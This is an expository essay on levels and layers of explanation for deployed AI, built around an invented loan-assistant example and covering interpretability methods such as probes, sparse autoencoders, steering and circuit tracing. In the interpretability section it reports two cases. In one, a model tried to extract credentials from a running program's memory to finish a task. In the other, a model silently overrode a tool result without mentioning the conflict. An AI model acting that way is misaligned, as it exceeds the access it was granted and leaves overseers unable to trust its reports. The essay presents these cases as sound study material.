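# Levels and layers of explanation for deployed AI systems

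## What there is to explain when an AI system is deployed

Explaining a deployed AI system means answering questions about why it produced a given output, or had a given effect, in real use. The field that studies such questions is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of its early work explained single predictions, for example by marking the part of an image that mattered most to the label a system gave it. Many systems now in use also search for documents, run other programs and give a result to a person who acts on it. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), methods built for single predictions fit these systems poorly because users, software and outside resources all affect what happens.

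In this invented example, a bank uses an assistant built on a language model to process loan applications. A woman asks for 15,000 euros to replace a delivery van. The assistant reads her application form, retrieves a credit file and sends figures from both to a scoring tool, which estimates an 11 percent chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 8 percent. The assistant drafts a letter of refusal, and a loan officer looks at the draft and signs it.

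"Why did the bank refuse her?" can be a question about any of five parts, or layers, of this deployment. (Layers differ from the levels that philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish, which are degrees of abstraction in describing one and the same thing.)

| Layer | A "why" question about the refusal | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | Why did the model turn this particular text into a refusal? | Measurements of the computations inside the model, and experiments that alter them |
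| Behaviour under test | Why does the assistant refuse applications like hers and pass others? | Controlled trials on many applications that differ in one respect at a time |
| Information and tool use | Why did the assistant have a risk figure of 11 percent to work from? | The stored record of the run, with the file, the tool calls and their results |
| Downstream effects | Why did a draft become a decision, and why did it cost her what it did? | Studies of officers and applicants, and comparisons of outcomes with and without the assistant |
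| Governance and responsibility | Why did the bank let an assistant draft refusals under an 8 percent limit, and who answers for it? | Policies, contracts, published documentation, testimony and law |

Suppose the stored record shows that the assistant retrieved the file of another customer with the same name. That correctly explains the 11 percent. But the assistant went ahead even though the addresses on the file and the form did not match. Tests with deliberately mismatched files would show how often it does this, but not what in the model's computation lets the mismatch pass. The officer's signature needs a separate explanation. Perhaps the officer had forty drafts to clear before lunch, on a screen that showed the score but not the file. The explanation would then include the bank's choice of that screen and workload.

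An engineer who could follow every step of the model's computation, from the application to the letter, would still not learn that the file was the wrong one. The model computes from the text it receives, and the computation would be the same if every line of that text were true.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a longer text such as a letter. What the model computes depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which are set during training. A training procedure repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the text that came next and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers usually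 follow this with further training on examples or ratings of good answers. They choose the design, the learning procedure and the data, but not the individual parameter values. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers therefore do not wholly determine how the finished network solves its problem.

A prompt is the text that the model receives on a given occasion. The bank's prompt holds standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, along with the application form and whatever else the software adds. In retrieval, a program searches a database and copies what it finds into the prompt. In a tool call, the model produces text in a fixed format that names a program, such as the bank's scoring tool, and the values to feed it. The surrounding software, rather than the model, recognises the format, runs the program and puts the result into the prompt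 for the next step.

The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not fully settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The paper makes a narrow proposal for present-day neural networks, in which the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which specifies exactly how those parameters turn an input into an output. The system consists of one or more models, an interface to some environment, and the configuration that connects them with any other components.

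By this test, the bank's system prompt, its credit database and its 8 percent limit all lie outside the model. So does the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of the next word. An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters added to an existing model, lies inside it. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are harder to classify, because some follow hand-written rules and others are trained networks. Sun and colleagues also assign training data to the model and retrieved data to the system. This distinction matters for the applicant, because retraining the language model would not correct an error in the file.

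The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under Recital 97, in the text on *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The Act does not define "AI model", and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* connects this gap with uncertainty about who takes on a provider's duties after modifying a model. A Chinese court also had to distinguish model from system in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe. It convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material, and placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had put around the model had elicited the output.

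The bank's assistant is an agent, a system in which a model takes a series of actions, usually with tools, to reach a goal. "Agent" has no legal definition in the EU, but the European Commission expects that an agent will typically count as an AI system, since it will usually have an interface. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses a language model as its reasoning engine but is not itself a language model. It argues that explanations of the parts do not add up to an explanation of the whole. One reason is that the explanations come in different units. A map of important pixels, a set of weights on words and a log of actions have no common scale on which to compare them. Another reason is that an error may not cause a visible failure until several steps later. An error of perception at one step may narrow the reasoning two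 steps later, affect the choice of tool two steps after that, and show up as a failure only at the seventh step. The paper bases this argument on how such systems are built and offers no experiment to support it, but the loan case shows the same delay, since the wrong file arrives early and the harm appears in the last document. *From Features to Actions* (2026) accordingly seeks to explain the whole run, including its tool calls and retrieved evidence.

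### Explanation, interpretability, transparency and justification

Writers use these four words in conflicting ways, and Mittelstadt says in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that no broadly agreed definitions exist. The ideas themselves are still distinct.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and in the cases that concern him the answer cites causes. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A three-line lending rule is interpretable even if nobody explains it, because people can understand it by reading it. The meaning of transparency is more contested. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, use the word for how much a system discloses about its internal workings and training data, whereas Mittelstadt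 uses it for information about how people designed, tested and govern the system. The second sense is more useful for the bank because it covers the officer's workload and the origin of the 8 percent limit, which no disclosure about the network would reveal.

A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good, whether or not those grounds produced it. Suppose the letter tells the applicant that her income does not cover the repayments. If the bank's rules make that a ground for refusal and the figures are right, the letter justifies the refusal. But the assistant may have drafted the refusal because of the score, and might have done so even if she had earned twice as much. In that case the explanation would lack faithfulness, which is the extent to which an explanation reports what produced the output. Conversely, "The assistant retrieved another customer's file" may be a faithful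 explanation without justifying the decision.

Miller observes that the person who explains and the person who listens may want different things, and that when the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve better than the true one. An applicant deciding whether to contest a bank's refusal needs the true explanation. Whether she can get it depends partly on what Mittelstadt calls traceability. The bank has to record the right data while the system operates, because it can't reconstruct an explanation later from data it didn't keep.

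Some philosophers doubt that explanations are needed if a system is reliable enough. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews several arguments for this view, including one from medicine that clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works. He replies that a doctor can still say why she chose aspirin for this patient, for instance because it had helped others with the same symptoms. He adds that a good general record does not settle whether a particular output should be believed. The second point seems stronger for lending. An assistant that errs in one case out of a thousand is reliable by most standards, but its output for the woman with the wrong credit file is still an error.

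### Refused rather than what?

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of what they expected, rather than every cause of the event. Miller considers this contrastive character of explanation one of the most important findings that philosophy and psychology offer XAI. The event that occurred is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil. Buijsman borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That explained why he had not eaten the food, but Lipton wanted to know why he had not left it on the plate.

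The foil can determine which layer holds the answer. The bank refused the applicant rather than approve her because the score exceeded the limit. It refused her rather than offer a smaller sum perhaps because the system prompt contains no instructions about smaller sums. It refused her rather than send the application to a specialist perhaps because management had ended such referrals for loans under 20,000 euros. All three explanations can be true together.

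Other contrasts involve two actual events. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses "congruent question" for one about why P happened in this situation while Q happened in another, and "alternative question" for *Why P rather than Q?*, where Q is only imagined. "Why did you refuse me and approve my brother, who earns less?" is a congruent question, and answering it requires the records of two runs. Answering "Why refuse me now, when you approved me last spring?" requires knowing what changed in between, which might be the applicant's finances, the bank's limit or the version of the model.

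A contrastive question is usually easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer has to cite only what differs between fact and foil. But people often leave the foil unspoken. Miller reports Lipton's point that reading "why refused?" as "why refused rather than not refused?" doesn't help, since answering it amounts to listing all the causes. Not everyone accepts that every "why" question contains a hidden contrast. Miller also discusses Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about, typically out of curiosity, and that answering them requires an unbroken chain of causes over time. An investigator reconstructing the afternoon the letter went out might well be asking that kind of question.

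On the philosopher Woodward's account, which Buijsman sets out, X is a cause of Y if an intervention that changes X, and reaches Y only through X, also changes Y. An explanation has to name X and state a general relation between X and Y that gives the actual outcome for the actual value of X and correctly gives a different outcome for at least one other value. The credit file, the 8 percent limit, the model's parameters and the officer's habits can all meet this condition, provided that changing each would have changed the result, and none of them displaces the others as "the" cause.

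### Who is asking

Zednik takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys the idea that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for explaining it. His example is a system that rates the risk of loans. A bank teller has to know to enter the date of birth with the year first. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with default, and a software engineer has to know which internal variables to alter if it has. According to Zednik, several of these people need to look more at the incomes and lives that the variables represent than at the inside of the machine.

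Both the loan example and the list of roles come from Tomsett and colleagues, who distinguish six groups: people who create a system, people who operate it, people who make decisions with it, people affected by those decisions, people whose data was used in training, and people who examine the system. In their lending example, they count customer-facing staff as operators because they only communicate the result, and reserve the role of decision-maker for the senior employees who set the rules. The officer in the invented case would therefore be an operator, signing a decision that others made.

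Later work groups people differently. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) uses four groups, and *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses five. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) argues that any such grouping is too coarse and sorts needs by the question asked. The applicant's case supports this, because she asks both "Why not approved?" and "What would I have to change to get approved?" If the bank used the wrong file, the first question has a clear answer, but there may be nothing she can change to get approved.

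The parties' interests also conflict. An applicant wants to know how to lower her score, and the lender, as Tomsett and colleagues note, may worry that applicants who understand the scoring will game it. The officer wants to know before signing whether to distrust this draft. An engineer asks which component to repair, and an auditor asks whether some groups are refused more often than others, which no single letter can show. A court hearing the applicant's complaint would ask the narrower question of whether the bank failed to carry out a check it owed her. It would want to see the record of the run and the bank's written procedures, and probably to hear from the officer.

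## Ways of dividing explanations into levels and layers

Two explanations can differ in level (how abstractly they describe a thing) or in layer (which thing they describe). An engineer can describe the bank's scoring tool at different levels, as estimating the risk of default, carrying out a certain series of calculations, or switching transistors on and off in a server. The credit file, the language model and the loan officer belong to different layers.

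The distinction matters when counting causes. The tool's calculation and the switching of its transistors are one process described in two ways, so it makes no sense to ask how much each contributed to the refusal. The bank could not change the calculation without also changing what the transistors do. The wrong credit file and the officer's workload are two separate causes, and the bank could correct the file without changing the workload.

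Confusing levels with layers can also lead an investigator to look in the wrong place. Suppose an auditor wants to know why the bank refuses everyone above 8 percent. She reads a summary of the software, then the code, then the machine instructions. Each description is more detailed than the last, but none explains the limit, because a committee chose it.

The word "level" is also ambiguous. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) distinguish levels of organisation, where a whole is above its parts, from levels of analysis, which are ways of describing one system. The bank's deployment is at a higher level of organisation than the language model, which is one of its parts, but a description of the deployment is not a more abstract description of the model.

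### One system at several levels

The best-known levels of analysis come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed three in 1982 for explaining brains and other information-processing systems. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that computation suits its environment. The algorithmic level covers the procedure the system uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

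Zednik adapts this scheme to AI by assigning the questions "what" and "why" to the computational level, "how" to the algorithmic level and "where" to the implementational level. For the bank's scoring tool, the answer to "what" is a list or formula that gives the risk figure for every combination of income, date of birth and address. The answer to "why" is a regularity in the world that the formula tracks, such as the higher rate of missed repayments among earlier borrowers with low incomes. This regularity explains why the tool generally rates people with certain incomes as risky, but it can't explain the rating of the woman with the van, because the tool received somebody else's figures.

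An engineer answers the "how" question by finding the steps between input and output. Zednik imagines a network that puts an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme into a category it has formed, roughly "foolhardy", although a bank employee would see nothing unusual in the application. The "where" question usually concerns only hardware engineers, but it may also matter to an applicant who wants to know which country's law covers her data, or to investigators who need to recover data from a crashed car's computer.

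Marr's levels are harder to apply to a trained network than to ordinary software. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that a language model's abilities keep surprising engineers even though all three levels seem to be answered already. The engineers understand the hardware, know the series of matrix multiplications that turns input into output, and chose the training objective. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), applying Marr's levels to a trained network without first interpreting its internal states gives only trivial results, such as the statement that its algorithm is the calculation it performs. A useful account of the algorithm would describe the procedure the network has learned.

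"Algorithm" can mean either the procedure that trains a network or the procedure that the trained network follows. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) recommend Marr's levels as a common vocabulary for debates that otherwise repeat without resolution, but they apply the levels to learning. When they analyse a network that learns which actions earn the most reward, they put the training procedure at the algorithmic level and the network's architecture at the implementational level. Keller and Eisenmann instead put the calculations that an architecture specifies at the algorithmic level. This disagreement supports Angelou's view of the scheme. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls it a "leaky abstraction" for language models, meaning that anyone who draws a line between two levels has to argue for it.

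Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* instead divides knowledge of a program into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. The bank might know that its scoring tool adds up weighted figures for income, debts and past repayments, but not that a line of code treats a blank income field as zero. It might know both and still not know that the tool received another customer's figures on a particular afternoon.

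Creel argues that one kind of transparency does not guarantee another, and gives examples from science. In a small neural network, a person can trace how every unit responds to an image and still not know what rule the network has learned for classifying it. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had not known about. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

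Functional and run transparency resemble Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels, as Creel notes. But run transparency also involves another layer of the deployment because it includes the input data. Creel's example is a score that uses a defendant's number of earlier arrests to predict whether they will reoffend. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the score will be biased even if the algorithm and the code contain no mistakes. To find the bias, someone has to ask how the arrest figures were produced.

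### Five schemes compared

Regulators and researchers have proposed several divisions that cover more than the program itself. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, distinguishes six types of explanation for decisions made with AI. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. A responsibility explanation identifies who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review, and a data explanation identifies the data used in the decision. The other three cover fairness, safety and performance, and impact on individuals and society.

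Each type of explanation has a process side, which covers whether the organisation followed good practice, and an outcome side, which covers the particular decision. For the data explanation, the process side would cover how the bank vets its sources of credit files. The outcome side would tell the applicant which file the bank used and where it came from, which could have exposed the mistake at once. But the ICO describes the primary aim of these explanations as justifying a result to the person it affects, and a justification does not always accurately describe how the system produced the result.

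In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson starts with the human actions that led to a system's sale or use. Two other kinds of explanation come from varying the inputs to see when the output changes and from keeping a log of inputs and decisions. Two more come from building a system with representations that people can read, such as decision trees, and from fitting a simpler model to an opaque one. The sixth, which she considers useless, describes what every weight, or parameter, in a neural network does. She would require records of human actions for commercial software, and she thinks that AI which affects people who did not build it should probably come with logs and a way to vary the inputs. She would let vendors decide whether to provide readable representations or simpler models, as long as the law holds them accountable for what their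 systems do.

Preece, Cerutti and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, propose a single "explanation object" from which each recipient can unpack what they need. It has three linked layers. Traceability ties the explanation to internal states of the model, justification relates features of the input to the output in terms that people understand, and assurance refers to the policies that give recipients confidence in the system. In their military example, software monitoring a marketplace by camera detects apparent violence, and rhythmic chanting in sound recordings helps identify it as a harmless dance. Traceability would pick out the movements and sounds that mattered, justification would explain why the scene was classified as a dance, and assurance would show that the system had taken the possibility of an attack into account.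 The scheme suits an analyst who has to act on one output, but an explanation object for the loan refusal would have no obvious place for the officer's forty drafts.

Two further schemes organise tests and audits, which supply evidence for explanations. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) distinguishes capability evaluation, which tests the technical components in isolation, from human interaction evaluation and systemic impact evaluation. As *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises the scheme, capability tests can give early signs of harm but are not enough to establish it, because harm depends on who uses a system and for what. When Google DeepMind (2023) collected the available safety evaluations of generative AI, 85.6 percent concerned capability, 9.1 percent human interaction and 5.3 percent systemic impact.

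*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) combines governance, model and application audits. Governance audits examine an organisation's processes, while model and application audits examine performance. The three give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. In the bank's case, an audit of the language model might find it competent, and an audit of its supplier might find good procedures. Only an audit of the bank's application would reveal the fault in matching customers to files.

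The table compares these schemes with the five layers of a deployment. "Partly" means that a scheme covers only some of a layer's evidence.

| Scheme | Internal mechanisms | Behaviour under test | Information and tool use | Downstream effects | Governance and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Partly: rationale | Covered: fairness, safety and performance | Partly: data | Covered: impact | Covered: responsibility |
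| Bryson | Partly: readable representations and simpler models | Covered: varied inputs | Covered: logs | Omitted | Covered: human actions |
| Preece and colleagues | Covered: traceability | Omitted | Partly: input features | Omitted | Partly: policies, in assurance |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Omitted | Covered: capability | Omitted | Covered: human interaction and systemic impact | Omitted |
| Mökander and colleagues | Omitted | Covered: model and application audits | Omitted | Partly: application audits | Covered: governance audits |

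Only Bryson's logs fully cover information and tool use, probably because the schemes date from a time when few deployed systems searched for documents and ran other programs on their own. The omissions also reflect different purposes. Weidinger and colleagues wanted to know whether systems cause harm, a question that doesn't require naming the responsible manager.

Other writers use "levels" and "layers" differently. *LEx* (Singh, Cheong and colleagues, 2021) uses "layers" for increasing amounts of content. A refused borrower might learn that income counted, then how much income would have sufficed, and then that she could get a second job. The third layer is not always welcome, and Singh and colleagues cite research in which people found advice to look for better-paid work condescending. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley,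 Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) uses "levels" for explanations that go beyond a single decision to an agent's motives and its expectations of others. Both papers divide explanations by what the listener is told, and a borrower could receive every layer in *LEx* without learning that the bank had the wrong file.

### Accounts and synapses

Bryson's objection to the sixth kind of explanation grew out of a dispute at a conference in Tallinn, where the physicist Steve Hsu argued that deep explanation of AI is impossible because nobody knows what every weight in a deep neural network does. Bryson replies that such an explanation would be useless anyway. An auditor examining a bank needs its accounts, not a map of its employees' synapses. The equivalent of those accounts is the records of human actions that every software company should be able to produce.

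She also considers the objection that an auditor can question the accountant. She answers that the accountant can at best offer a simplified model of his own behaviour, and only if he remembers well, understood what he was doing and is not lying. Developers can already fit simplified models to neural networks. Finally, she compares weights to the molecules of a table. People setting a table do not worry about whether its molecules will hold together, because molecules are the wrong level of abstraction for the task.

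The two analogies support different conclusions. A table and its molecules are one thing at two levels, so the table analogy bears on how finely to describe a network. A bank's accounts are separate records that bankers keep because rules require them to write down each transaction. They belong to a different layer from the bankers' synapses and are not an abstract description of them. The bank analogy is therefore a good argument for keeping records of an AI system's use, but it does not show that examining the inside of the network would add nothing.

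In some cases the records are enough. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. According to the preliminary findings that Dazeley and colleagues report, the system detected her six seconds before the impact and determined 1.3 seconds before it that emergency braking was necessary. The car did not brake because emergency manoeuvres were not enabled, a precaution against erratic driving. This explains the failure to brake without any study of a neural network, and it directs attention to the people who chose that setting. Explaining why the system took 4.7 seconds to go from detecting her to determining that braking was necessary would require looking further into the software.

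Records of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish two procedures that would leave the same record. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on small networks that had learned to solve sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket first (2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1). It could also keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs where the brackets require it (5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1). Both methods always give the same answer, so it is impossible to tell from a log of correct answers which one a network uses.

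But the methods produce different intermediate values. After reading the 3, a network that finishes brackets first should hold −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such values from the first one's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. Knowing the method could help an engineer predict where the network will fail on longer sums, because each method requires it to remember different things.

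Philosophers who defend mechanistic explanation would generalise from cases like this. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the thing to be explained. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, borrows the motto "explaining why by explaining how" and applies it to neural networks. Researchers break the network's task into smaller operations, find the components that perform them, and combine these into a model of the whole network. Creel points out that on some leading accounts of this kind, inputs and outputs alone are not enough for an explanation. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add the practical reason that society needs to understand how a system's parts function in order to make it safe.

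Rabiza concedes to Bryson that single neurons are often poor units for human understanding, which is why researchers look for larger groups of them, and that how far down an explanation should go depends on practical considerations and the interests of the people who want it. They still disagree about whether networks contain parts of intermediate size that people can understand and use, and analogies with banks or tables cannot settle that. Nobody in this debate is asking for a list of what every weight does. Bryson's position is stronger as a proposal about what the law should require than as a claim about what engineers need, and she allows that extra sources of knowledge generally help.

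### Explanations read at the wrong level

Miller advises researchers to state which level an explanation is aimed at, because "why" questions differ by level. An answer to why a planning program chose a certain step may cite the goal of the plan, but an answer to why the program took an hour to find that step has to cite the algorithm.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) accuses the field of ignoring such differences, which it calls "level confusion". It distinguishes an algorithmic, a psychological and a behavioural level, and argues that most XAI techniques produce results at the algorithmic level, which people then read at the psychological or behavioural one. Suppose a technique gives the applicant's income a high score for its influence on the draft letter, and the officer tells her that the assistant was worried about her income. The score supports the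 claim that the draft depended on her income, but not that the assistant was worried. The paper compares this mistake to people saying they chose a seat for its comfort or light when they in fact chose it because of their handedness.

The charge is fair where an explanation describes a statistical result in terms of belief and reasoning, but some of the evidence for it is less relevant. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which 25 percent of the explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave a wrong rationale for a correct label. This doesn't show that a confusion of levels produced the wrong rationales, since a model can also get the facts of a news story wrong.

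Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing the black box with a "behavioral box," in which qualified experts verify and certify a system's outputs and users rely on the certificate. They would leave the study of a model's internals to technical specialists. Like the argument from aspirin that Buijsman discusses, this proposal does not settle individual cases, since a certified assistant can still retrieve the wrong file.

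### Finding the source of a pattern

Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose a rule for tracing a pattern in an agent's behaviour to its source. They divide an agent into two layers. The foundational computational layer makes behaviour possible and consists of the agent's architecture, memory, perception and attention, and representations. The behavioural modulation layer shapes how that behaviour appears in context and consists of the agent's role, objectives, interactions with others and governing rules.

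To apply the rule, an investigator varies the prompts, roles, objectives and constraints and checks whether the pattern persists. If it does, its source is probably foundational, usually the model; if it shifts, the source is probably in the setting. Zhang and colleagues want organisations to locate the source before they choose a remedy, because a new instruction or an output filter may hide, but not remove, a bias that training has built into the parameters. They propose the rule but report no experiment in which it identified an already known source.

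A pattern can persist through many changes to a system without coming from the model. Suppose a bank's assistant refuses self-employed applicants more often than employees with the same yearly income. The bank rewrites the system prompt in ten ways, casts the assistant first as a cautious underwriter and then as a friendly adviser, and raises the limit from 8 to 10 percent. The gap remains, so the bank concludes that the model is biased and pays for retraining. But the gap remained because the bank never changed the scoring tool, which the assistant called in every trial and which counts a month without income as a missed salary.

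If a problem persists when an investigator varies some factors, that is evidence that those factors don't cause it. It is evidence that the model is the cause only to the extent that everything else has varied too, which is hard to achieve in a system with retrieval, tools and filters. The two layers also don't match the division between the model and the rest of the system. Zhang and colleagues list retrieval and "context design" among the possible causes of supposedly foundational problems, though a bank can change both without touching the model. They also count reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among the tools that work mainly on the modulation layer, although it changes the model's parameters.

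A pattern that shifts can also mislead. If the assistant refuses more applications when they contain the word "urgent", the refusals vary with the text, but another model might not respond to that word. Training produced the sensitivity, and the wording only triggers it. Zhang and colleagues allow for such interactions between the layers, but a rule that sorts patterns into persistent and shifting ones does not identify them separately.

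The bank could learn more by also changing the model while keeping the setting fixed. If the gap for self-employed applicants persisted with a second model, the cause would more likely be the scoring tool or another shared part, although two models trained on similar text may share a bias. The easiest test would be to keep the same model and correct how the tool treats months without income. If that closed the gap, the bank would know that the tool's treatment of those months needed repair.

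## Evidence from inside the model

A language model turns its prompt into numbers and transforms them many times before it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations depend on the text, so two different loan applications produce different activations. Activations are the main evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a model's outputs by the computations inside it.

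The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes it through a long series of stages that each add something to it. (Engineers call these stages layers, but they are different from the layers of a deployment.) Let *h* stand for the vector at one token after one stage. Nothing in the design assigns a meaning to any number in *h*, so someone who prints it out sees only a list of decimals.

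In the loan case, the assistant went ahead even though the addresses on the credit file and the application form did not match. An investigator with access to the activations could ask whether the model represented the mismatch and, if so, whether that representation affected the letter. The second question is about cause, and some methods can answer only the first.

### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from *h*. To build one, the investigator would write several hundred applications, half with matching addresses and half without. She would run the model on each and record *h* at the same stage and position. She would then look for a vector *w* whose product with *h*, written *w*·*h*, tends to be high for mismatches and low for matches. The product multiplies each number in *h* by its counterpart in *w* and adds up the results. A simple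 choice for *w* is the average *h* for mismatches minus the average *h* for matches. Finally, she would test the probe on applications she had not used to build it.

If the probe does well, *h* contains information about the mismatch. This is only a correlation, because the model may carry the information through every stage without using it to write the letter. The same caution applies to the network for nested brackets that Zednik describes, since a probe can read a running total that the network never uses. But that experiment is stronger than most because it compared two rival procedures instead of reporting how well one fitted.

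A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns, from the activations on a large amount of text, to approximate each one as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant vector, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the learned list, and each *a* measures how strongly its *d* is present in *h*. Training penalises errors in the approximation and the use of many *d*s at once, so nearly every *a* is zero for any one token. Researchers call each *d* a feature. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active and choose a label that fits them, such as "conflicting addresses".

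The label is an interpretation of those passages. A feature labelled "guilt" is active on text about guilt, but this does not show that the model feels guilt. Like a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds correlations. It can also miss things, so if no feature for conflicting addresses is active, the model may have ignored the conflict, or the autoencoder may never have learned such a feature.

### Changing activations

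To test for a cause, researchers change an activation while the model is running and compare the output with what it would otherwise have been. They can set part of *h* to zero, which they call ablation, or copy in the activation from a run on a different prompt, which they call patching. They can also push *h* in a chosen direction *v*, which they call steering:

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, so *α* sets the size of the push relative to *h*. If pushing along the "conflicting addresses" direction makes the assistant stop and query the file, while pushes of the same size in random directions do not, then the direction causally affects the output in Woodward's sense.

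Steering a feature may not have the effect that its label suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model offered only to selected partners, gives an example. A user asked an early version of the model to submit a signed change to some code, but the model lacked the credentials for signing. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. When Anthropic's researchers steered against this feature, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. When they steered moderately towards it, the model also searched for credentials less, but because it more often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents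 both the risky act and its bad associations.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Networks often contain redundant pathways, so removing a component that matters may change nothing because another one compensates. Strong steering can also produce activations that no ordinary text would produce, and the output is then weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Circuit tracing is an attempt to recover the path from input to output as a chain of features. One way is to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose links estimate how much each feature influenced later features or the output. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how much a result would change if a feature became very slightly more active.

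*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used such a graph to study Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run the calculation as code. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. Both features influenced the final answer, but the first had a stronger influence.

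This is more informative than a probe because it indicates which of two pieces of information prevailed and where each came from. But gradients only estimate causes. They describe the effects of very small changes, and removing a feature entirely may have a different effect. The graph also leaves out any influence that the sparse autoencoder failed to capture. Researchers therefore check a traced circuit by intervening on it. As in this example, the bank's assistant could in principle override a result from the scoring tool, and nobody reading the letter would know.

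### Putting activations into words

Labels, graphs and probes all take work to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that outputs ordinary prose, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both initially copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and has to produce a vector *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*.

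Training repeats this on activations from a large collection of text to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild *h* more accurately from its paragraph. Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense because the verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both models on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each token.

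The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The first round of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

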